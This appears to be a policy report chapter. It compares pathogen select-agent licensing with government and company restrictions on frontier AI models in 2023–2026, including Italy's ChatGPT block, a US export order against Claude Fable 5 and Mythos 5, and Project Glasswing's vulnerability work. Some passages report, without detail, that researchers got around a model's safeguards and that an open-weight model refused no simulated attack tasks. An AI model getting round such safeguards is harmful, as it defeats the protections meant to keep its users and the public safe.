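The fall in foreign co-authorship of anthrax papers is odd, because the rules mainly restrict work with live, virulent bacteria, and the fall occurred in work that did not use them. Dias and colleagues had also expected research to concentrate in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, but it did not.

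The last row of the table received the most attention. Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of research on the listed pathogens had risen two- to fivefold, and The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* presented the laws as the cause. Morse gives the averages on which the estimate is based.

| Papers per million dollars | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
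| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −14 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −8 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | −9 | −35% |

The two- to fivefold figure does not account for the change in *Klebsiella* research, where the cost of a paper also rose by about half. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7-fold and that of an Ebola paper about 1.5-fold. The Ebola result also depends on whether the change is measured in percentages or absolute numbers. In absolute numbers, output fell by 8 papers per million dollars for Ebola and by 9 for *Klebsiella*, which would suggest that the rules did not harm Ebola research. Percentages seem the better choice because the three organisms started from different levels, but the evidence of a loss for Ebola is weak.

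The rise in funding is a bigger problem for the study. The anthrax letters led Congress to spend far more on biodefence at the same time as it tightened the rules. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' funding for bioterrorism research rose from $270 million in fiscal 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to Miller, in *Bioterrorism Research*. If a field gets five times as much money and publishes twice as many papers, papers per dollar fall by 60 per cent, even without new rules. Such a fall is likely when money arrives so quickly, because much of it goes on new buildings, training newcomers and animal tests of vaccines, which are expensive and produce few papers.

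*Klebsiella* research was outside both the rules and the biodefence programme, so comparing other research with it cannot separate their effects. A pathogen that received biodefence money but was not on the list would be a better comparison. Anthrax probably got a larger share of the new money than Ebola did, which would help explain anthrax's steeper fall. But Ebola laboratories already had to meet the highest safety standards, so the new security rules may have added less to their costs.

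The surge in funding also makes the increases in papers, authors and collaborations harder to interpret, because they might have been even larger under the old rules. The study therefore shows that the field could grow under strict licensing, but not that licensing was harmless.

Morse adds that universities were making grants cover more of their researchers' salaries, although this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. He co-chaired the committee that designed the original controls, so he is not a neutral critic, but his objections to the cost estimate are sound.

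### Other signs of a burden on research

Surveys and interviews suggest that the rules placed some burdens on researchers. In 2004 and 2005, more than a fifth of researchers working with listed agents reported effects on their collaborations, and about 40 per cent had spent research money on security upgrades. Most scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed by telephone thought collaboration had increased since 2002, but they complained about paperwork and slow transfers of samples, especially from abroad. In another survey that Morse cites, 93 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Such surveys can easily miss the people most affected, since some well-known scientists gave up this work rather than comply.

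Morse reports that 13,171 people had access at the end of 2012. By 2024, the number had fallen by about a third. The cost of compliance may have contributed, but smaller biodefence budgets could have too.

Wells and colleagues argue that the list discourages the research that would make these pathogens less dangerous. Laboratories choose easier organisms, which delays vaccines and treatments and so keeps the pathogen on the list. The government has changed Tier 1 only twice since creating it in 2012, both times to add an agent. But by March 2025 it had removed three species of *Brucella* from the main list, all of which were among the most commonly registered agents in 2024.

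Their own figures do not show that strict rules prevent progress. Treatments exist for 73 per cent of Tier 1 agents and about 13 per cent of the others, while vaccines exist for 73 per cent of Tier 1 agents and 38 per cent of the others. Some of these, such as the smallpox vaccine, are much older than the rules, and governments spend more on the agents they fear most. Still, money and official attention seem to affect progress more than the extra security requirements do.

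### What the rules prevented and what they missed

Between 2004 and 2010 the programme received no reports of theft and 88 reports of loss, only one of which proved to be real. In that case, a fungus disappeared in transit, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

More recent figures look similar. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* quotes the 2018 report to Congress, which lists 8 reported losses and 193 releases. A release means that a worker was exposed or an agent got past the laboratory's main containment. About two-thirds of the release reports came from unregistered organisations. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 9 reported losses and 273 releases in 2024. Eight of those losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case. None of the releases in either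 year made anyone ill.

These counts include only what laboratories noticed and reported. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax bacteria that it believed were dead. The shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade, which covered most of the period in which the programme had recorded only one real loss. Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017) describes a similar failure, in which a private laboratory had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training centre since 2011. The government found out in November 2016.

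The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for other cases in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The programme knew of 10 between 2003 and 2015. In its 2016 report, *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO identified 11 more and concluded that the true total was unknown, partly because the reporting form had no question about such failures.

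Theft is also hard to detect because pathogens reproduce. An employee could take a trace of anthrax bacteria from a vial and grow more at home, and the inventory would not change. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to see whether any is missing, but counting vials would not reveal this kind of theft. AI model weights pose the same problem because a thief can copy them without removing the original.

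The absence of attacks is weak evidence too. Suppose that, without the rules, someone would use a pathogen from an American laboratory in an attack once every 25 years on average. Even if the rules achieved nothing, there would be about a 41 per cent chance of no attack in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024. Wells and colleagues point out that the government has no mechanism to evaluate whether the rules reduce the risk.

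One clearer benefit is that the police could now act before an attack, because possessing the bacteria as Harris did would itself be a crime. The FBI also has a much better list of laboratories from which to start an investigation. In 2024 the programme passed 14 matters to the FBI, though it did not report how many were serious.

The rules are most useful for smallpox virus, which no longer exists in nature. They do much less to restrict access to plague bacteria, which infect wild rodents in the western United States, or ricin, which comes from castor beans. In 2013 two people in separate cases mailed ricin to President Obama without needing to get it from a laboratory.

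### Many holders under one gatekeeper

A federal monopoly on these agents would have excluded most of the laboratories that now work with them. Only 13 per cent of the organisations registered in 2024 belonged to the federal government, while 36 per cent were academic, 29 per cent belonged to state or other non-federal governments, and most of the rest were companies. Many groups can therefore try different approaches, and they can publish most of their results. Licensing restricts use, disclosure and competition much less than the early nuclear monopoly did.

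A single holder would have fewer buildings to guard and would rarely need to ship samples. But it might do little to stop employees from misusing their access. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and died before he could stand trial. Some scientists have questioned the evidence against him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access at a government laboratory, the kind of place where a single authority would keep its stocks. The risk from insiders depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of organisations. A federal monopoly would need roughly as many people to do the same research, so it would reduce this risk mainly by doing less.

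The expansion of biodefence created new laboratories and so increased the number of possible insiders. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) quotes Representative Bart Stupak complaining at a 2007 hearing that nobody in the federal government knew how many such laboratories the country had. Paying for many new laboratories can undo some of the safety a government gains from screening their staff.

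Even under licensing, the regulator may have a conflict of interest. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the programme regulates. A second audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), criticised this arrangement and contrasted it with Britain's, where an independent safety agency oversees the laboratories. The two American agencies have since agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories. An authority that was the only holder of advanced AI would have no equivalent partner, so outsiders would have to inspect it.

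Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, look to the programme for lessons on regulating AI, but note that AI's risks are hard to forecast, which would make the list difficult to copy. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, considers lists most suitable when researchers already know how dangerous an organism is, and less suitable for new or poorly understood risks. The dangers of anthrax were well known long before Congress regulated it. A developer may not know what a new AI model can do until after training it, so a licence based on a list of dangerous capabilities could come too late to control who builds the model. The developer could use the amount of compute as an early warning, but would still have to test the finished model to decide who should have access.

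## AI services cut off by governments: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Governments have twice taken an AI service away from its users almost overnight. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, and in June 2026 an American order led the company Anthropic to shut off its most capable public model worldwide for 19 days. Because the users and their projects stayed the same, researchers could estimate the effects of losing the tool. Their estimates are mostly small and partly contradict each other. The American order also revealed a practical problem with controlling use, because a company can't exclude people of certain nationalities without knowing every user's nationality.

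### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI's four-month-old chatbot. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis to collect and store huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, though they could still use some other tools that ran on its models, such as GitHub Copilot, which completes code for programmers. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns.

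Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first estimate of the damage, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, within three weeks of the block. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. Among developers in Italy who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing a new version of software fell by about 50 per cent on the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

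That figure is uncertain because it rests on few releases. Only about 2.4 per cent of these developers made one on a given day, and the Italian group contained roughly 960 people, so the estimate amounts to about two dozen missing releases. Its 95 per cent range is very roughly 10 to 90 per cent. There was no detectable change in broader measures of coding activity, or among developers who listed no organisation.

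Many Italians looked for a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day, a 100-point index of Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points. Over the week, use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that developers' output fell mainly because they spent time getting round the block.

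Two later studies used more developers and reached different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced their first paper and no longer used releases as the main measure. *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, followed developers for 16 weeks.

| Study | Developers | Period after the block began | All developers | Newer developers |
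|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Two working days | Releases down about 50% (those with an organisation only) | No detectable fall in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days | No detectable change in output | Chance of producing anything in a day up 8 to 9% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Four weeks, plus four after it ended | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

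The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and suggest that it had been giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners suffered most and had not fully recovered four weeks after the service returned.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to capture how people develop software. This can't be the whole explanation, because they already estimate a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week. The two teams also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, but neither difference obviously explains the opposite results.

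The 6.4 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. In the weekly estimates of Bonabi and colleagues, Italian output was already falling relative to France and Portugal in the two months before the block, although none of the weekly differences was statistically significant. When only the last four weeks before the block are used for comparison, the estimated fall is about 4 per cent. However, some Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the true effect of losing it larger than the estimate.

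The teams also disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023, and Claude only in 2024. They also found similar falls for programming languages that Copilot supported and those it did not, which suggests that few developers switched to it. A modest loss of output seems likely, but the Italian evidence cannot establish its size or who bore it.

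### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defensive work.

Before the order, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised this with the White House on 11 June, according to McCann (2026) in *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive,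 Dario Amodei, that he was making a "bad decision" by not withdrawing the model.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

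The letter did not describe the security concern in any detail. Officials told Anthropic about the weakness in the safeguards. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official gave a further reason, saying the models should stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take several weeks.

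On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, share information about misuse quickly and provide computing power for government testing. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

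### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a procedure that lets it privately tell one company that a product now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreigners from every country.

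American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule clearly covers giving a foreign engineer access to a model's weights. But a customer who asks the model questions never sees its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply may be that customers could copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. However, the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules don't usually count the possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it.

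In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later, so a court had little reason to settle the question. If the department's reading of the statute is right, the government can already decide who uses an American model without owning the company or asking Congress for a new law. That is one of the three powers of a single authority, and it comes from a statute written mainly for goods and technical data.

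### How dangerous was the weakness?

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later reported that several less capable models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests.

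If so, the order removed very little danger, since those models stayed online. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's case looks better given what officials knew on 12 June. Someone had found a way past some of the safeguards within three days of release, and officials could not rule out that someone would find a more serious one. This could justify a brief investigation, but it is less clear why it justified a rule about foreigners, which would have left American criminals free to use the model.

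Many outside experts reacted with disbelief. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In his view, the company had little reason to complain that a government believed its warnings after it had spent months describing its technology as dangerous.

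Some people suspected a political motive, because in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But hostility to one company is probably not the full explanation, since Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

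Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes the more useful criticism that the United States had no standard process for judging such a risk and no proportionate way to respond to it. The new filter that ended the dispute was a much smaller measure than a worldwide shutdown, and a government with a standard process might have asked for it first.

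### What users lost in June 2026

The best measurement comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua compared 297 GitHub developers who used Fable during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable, and measured the share of their proposed code changes that were merged into a project within seven days.

Fable had scored 80.0 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, against 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8. If a lead of that size matters in everyday work, Fable's users should have done worse during the shutdown. Their acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, but the 95 per cent range was −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. They did not obviously slow down either, as each developer proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the shutdown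 and 5.2 after Fable returned.

Developers switched quickly. Fable's share of their identifiable work fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, and three-quarters of that work moved to Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable came back, its share recovered to only 27 per cent. Some developers may have decided the older model was good enough. Price is another likely reason, because after 7 July subscribers had to pay for Fable with separate usage credits.

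Hua's measure could miss a real loss. About 93 per cent of these developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable existed, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers had approved 95 per cent of the accepted ones themselves. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether a developer was satisfied, and does not measure how long the work took or how good it was. Hua also checked measures with more room to improve, such as the share of changes accepted within an hour, and found no effect.

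Close substitutes were also available for many other tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on open-ended business cases and found Fable nearly indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model.

Some users felt the loss much more than these averages suggest. McCann quotes a product manager who felt "quasi-lobotomized" working without Mythos and believed it would have finished several important tasks before lunch. Automated processes that companies had built on the models stopped mid-task. Security teams using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems probably had the poorest substitutes, since no other model was as good at that. The think tank CEPA argues that the order harmed these teams, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. There is no estimate for scientists either.

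### Why allied governments worried

The order made no exception for allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, worried about relying too much on a few powerful AI tools.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. Something similar began within weeks of the Fable order. According to Lawfare, Japan's leading AI laboratory advertised a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

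This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one country to control access to advanced AI. Each time that country cuts off its allies, it gives them another reason to develop AI it can't control. Few of them could build frontier systems in the near term, because the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. Many would instead turn to open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

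Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are already useful for attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. An order meant to keep cyberweapons from foreigners could therefore push some foreigners towards models that no company can monitor or switch off.

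### Checking the nationality of every user

Italy's block depended on location, which a website can estimate from a user's internet address. Such a rule is easy to apply, but users can easily evade it with a VPN, and many rushed to do so. The American order depended on nationality, which an internet address does not reveal. ISACA, an association for information technology professionals, concludes that a company can divide users by citizenship only if it knows every user's identity.

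The burden therefore falls mainly on people the rule is not meant to exclude. An American would have to prove citizenship or lawful residence to use the model, because otherwise a foreigner could claim to be American. An ordinary driving licence would not be enough, since foreigners can have one.

Even accurate checks would make many mistakes for a large service. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 30 million of whom are legally allowed to use its best model, and its check is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The check would turn away 300,000 people who are allowed to use the model and admit 700,000 who are not. Some of the people it correctly approved would also lend their accounts to others.

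The rule is harder still to apply to business customers, because an AI developer may know that a bank has an account without knowing which employee wrote a request, or whether a person wrote it at all. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that the rule could cover requests from internal tools and automated agents. It suggested that companies identify which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly, and record when they cut off access. Enforcing the rule would thus require thousands of employers to check their own staff.

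Anthropic moved towards identity checks during the shutdown. BitsMinds, a small news site, reported that a revised privacy policy would let the company collect "Verification Data", and that Americans could regain access by showing a government identity document. Business customers would not have this option. The policy was due to take effect on 8 July, a week after Fable had returned to everyone, so the shutdown ended before the checks could be tested.

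Other ways of controlling use require monitoring too. Anthropic uses filters to check requests to Fable for signs of hacking, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Filtering requests by content seems better suited to the danger than restricting users by nationality, because a harmful request is harmful whoever makes it. But it is also more intrusive in one respect, since a passport check does not require storing a user's conversations.

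A government can avoid checking millions of people by restricting a model to a short list of organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A short list is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule, but it takes the model away from nearly everybody.

### What a lasting restriction would add

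In both cases people lost one product and kept most of the alternatives. A single authority would probably restrict every model above some level of ability, so people could not simply switch to a rival's model. How much they lost would depend on whether the limit rose over time. The gap between the public's models and the authority's might stay roughly constant if the public always got models six months later, but it would grow with each new model if the limit stayed fixed. Anthropic had released two more versions of Opus by late September 2026, so a developer limited to Opus 4.8 since June would have been two versions behind.

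Hua found no increase in accepted work after ordinary upgrades either, which might suggest that falling behind does little harm. Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give AI the tasks that the older model can already do. But people tend to discover new uses slowly, and Fable's first users had only three days with it before losing access. They had hardly started trying projects that would have been impossible without it.

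A short cut-off can also make the harm of losing access look greater than it is. Part of the disruption comes from surprise, as companies discover that their software depends on a model they can no longer use. With a few months' warning, they could have prepared a replacement. A developer who expects the model back soon may also postpone a difficult task, which looks like lost output during the ban even if the developer completes it afterwards.

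Effects on science might take years to appear, as they did with the wartime secrecy orders. A researcher who lost access to an AI model for 19 days in 2026 might have abandoned an idea that would have led to a discovery in 2029, and no comparison of coding activity that summer could detect that loss.

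## Frontier models withheld from the public in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general release and gave only to organisations it had vetted. In June, people who had used Fable for three days lost access to it. In the autumn, AI companies used unreleased models to settle well-known questions in computer science and mathematics, and then published the proofs.

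A safety authority might similarly let a few people use the best model while everyone else gets some of the results. Unlike such an authority, these companies had rivals, and some soon caught up.

### Who could use Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's access programme of the same name started with eleven partners: ten large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They used Mythos through a controlled service to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source projects, while Anthropic kept the weights. The company promised up to $100 million of free use. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what partners could publish, but Anthropic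 relaxed them in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and his co-author David Lie objected to the short list within days. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier 2026) argues that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux operating system. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, where a specialist could make up for what the model lacks. The argument resembles Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. Schneier and Lie wanted funded access for academics, and they disliked a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic itself had suggested that an independent body might eventually be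 better suited to such work.

European governments complained too. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that none of them had access when euro-area finance ministers discussed the model on 4 May. Germany's central bank argued that banks could not test their defences realistically without it. The White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations, partly because it feared misuse, although the US National Security Agency was already using the model. But Switzerland's financial regulator warned that giving Mythos to many banks at once could overwhelm the teams handling its findings.

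On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations that had access.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American order of 12 June then blocked that access. Some early testers, including the network company Cisco, kept the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent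 weeks petitioning a private American laboratory, then learned that Washington could block access overnight.

Since 6 October, any security professional has been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer filters than ordinary customers get. This moves the programme from a short list of participants towards something closer to the licensing of pathogen laboratories.

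### More flaws than people could repair

Mythos found flaws much faster than its users could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs of all kinds in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with the public model Opus 4.6.

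Most partners have not published their repairs, so the best figures come from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects. The May column below combines the update with figures that Openwall (2026), a security website, copied from Anthropic's dashboard at the time. The November column comes from Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026), which also includes flaws that other Claude models found.

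| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number awaiting repair tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over this period, and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic does not hear about every repair and some of the reports are mistaken.

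The pace of repairs is limited by how many people are available to check and fix flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94 per cent of them as real, but each check takes skilled work. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies can fix their own code faster. Business customers used Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

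Some of the reported flaws also matter less than the early publicity suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severely. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs when its detailed ledger listed 202. He works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check this comparison against the published ledger.

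The ledger is a useful way to disclose dangerous findings gradually. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text has not changed. An AI authority could use the same method to prove when it made a discovery without revealing what it found. But the hash would not help outsiders build on the discovery before the authority published it.

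### How long the head start lasted

Restricting one company's model is useful only until someone else offers a similar one. By early June, a rival already had a model of this class, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. At the end of April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that the main practical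 difference was that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

Mythos soon moved ahead again. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

OpenAI could still monitor its customers and block dangerous requests, so GPT-5.5 did not give attackers everything Mythos would have given them. Open-weight models, which no company can monitor or withdraw, are a bigger problem for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best of these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

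That estimate came from comparisons with models older than Mythos. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview.

| Earlier model | Comparable later model | Who can use the later model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-5.5 (April) | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards | 3 weeks |
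| Opus 4.6 (February) | GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone with enough hardware | 4 months |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published in November) | Anyone with enough hardware | 5 months |

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company. Two new OpenAI models had completed a harder test that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed, so the leading companies still had an advantage.

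Restricting Mythos therefore delayed public access to this level of ability by at most about seven months, from the April announcement until November, when people could download a similar model. The delay may have been shorter for criminals, since The Next Web reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after its launch.

Some critics doubt that Mythos had much of a lead to protect. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. In a later post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But an attacker must also exploit the flaws, and Anthropic reported that Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while its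 previous best model managed two. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure the ability to build such attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Smaller models could therefore explain many of the same bugs and still be much less dangerous.

Mozilla was able to repair its browser within the seven months, but open-source volunteers needed far longer to work through their reports. It is much harder to say how many attacks the delay prevented. Some people called a wave of critical flaws disclosed in late October, including one in the software platform GitLab, "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's risks to computer security started to materialise. The wave came before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published, so that release cannot have caused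 it. Some of the disclosures may even have been good news, if defenders found the flaws before attackers did.

### Proofs from unreleased models

Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Mathematical proofs are usually much safer to publish, and in autumn 2026 they became the best example of how the public could benefit from a model without having access to it.

In October, an internal Anthropic model solved a famous problem about 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Checking every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists widely assumed to be true, even the best method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis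 with a method whose exponent grows more slowly. The model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI published its own AI's refutation on 26 October.

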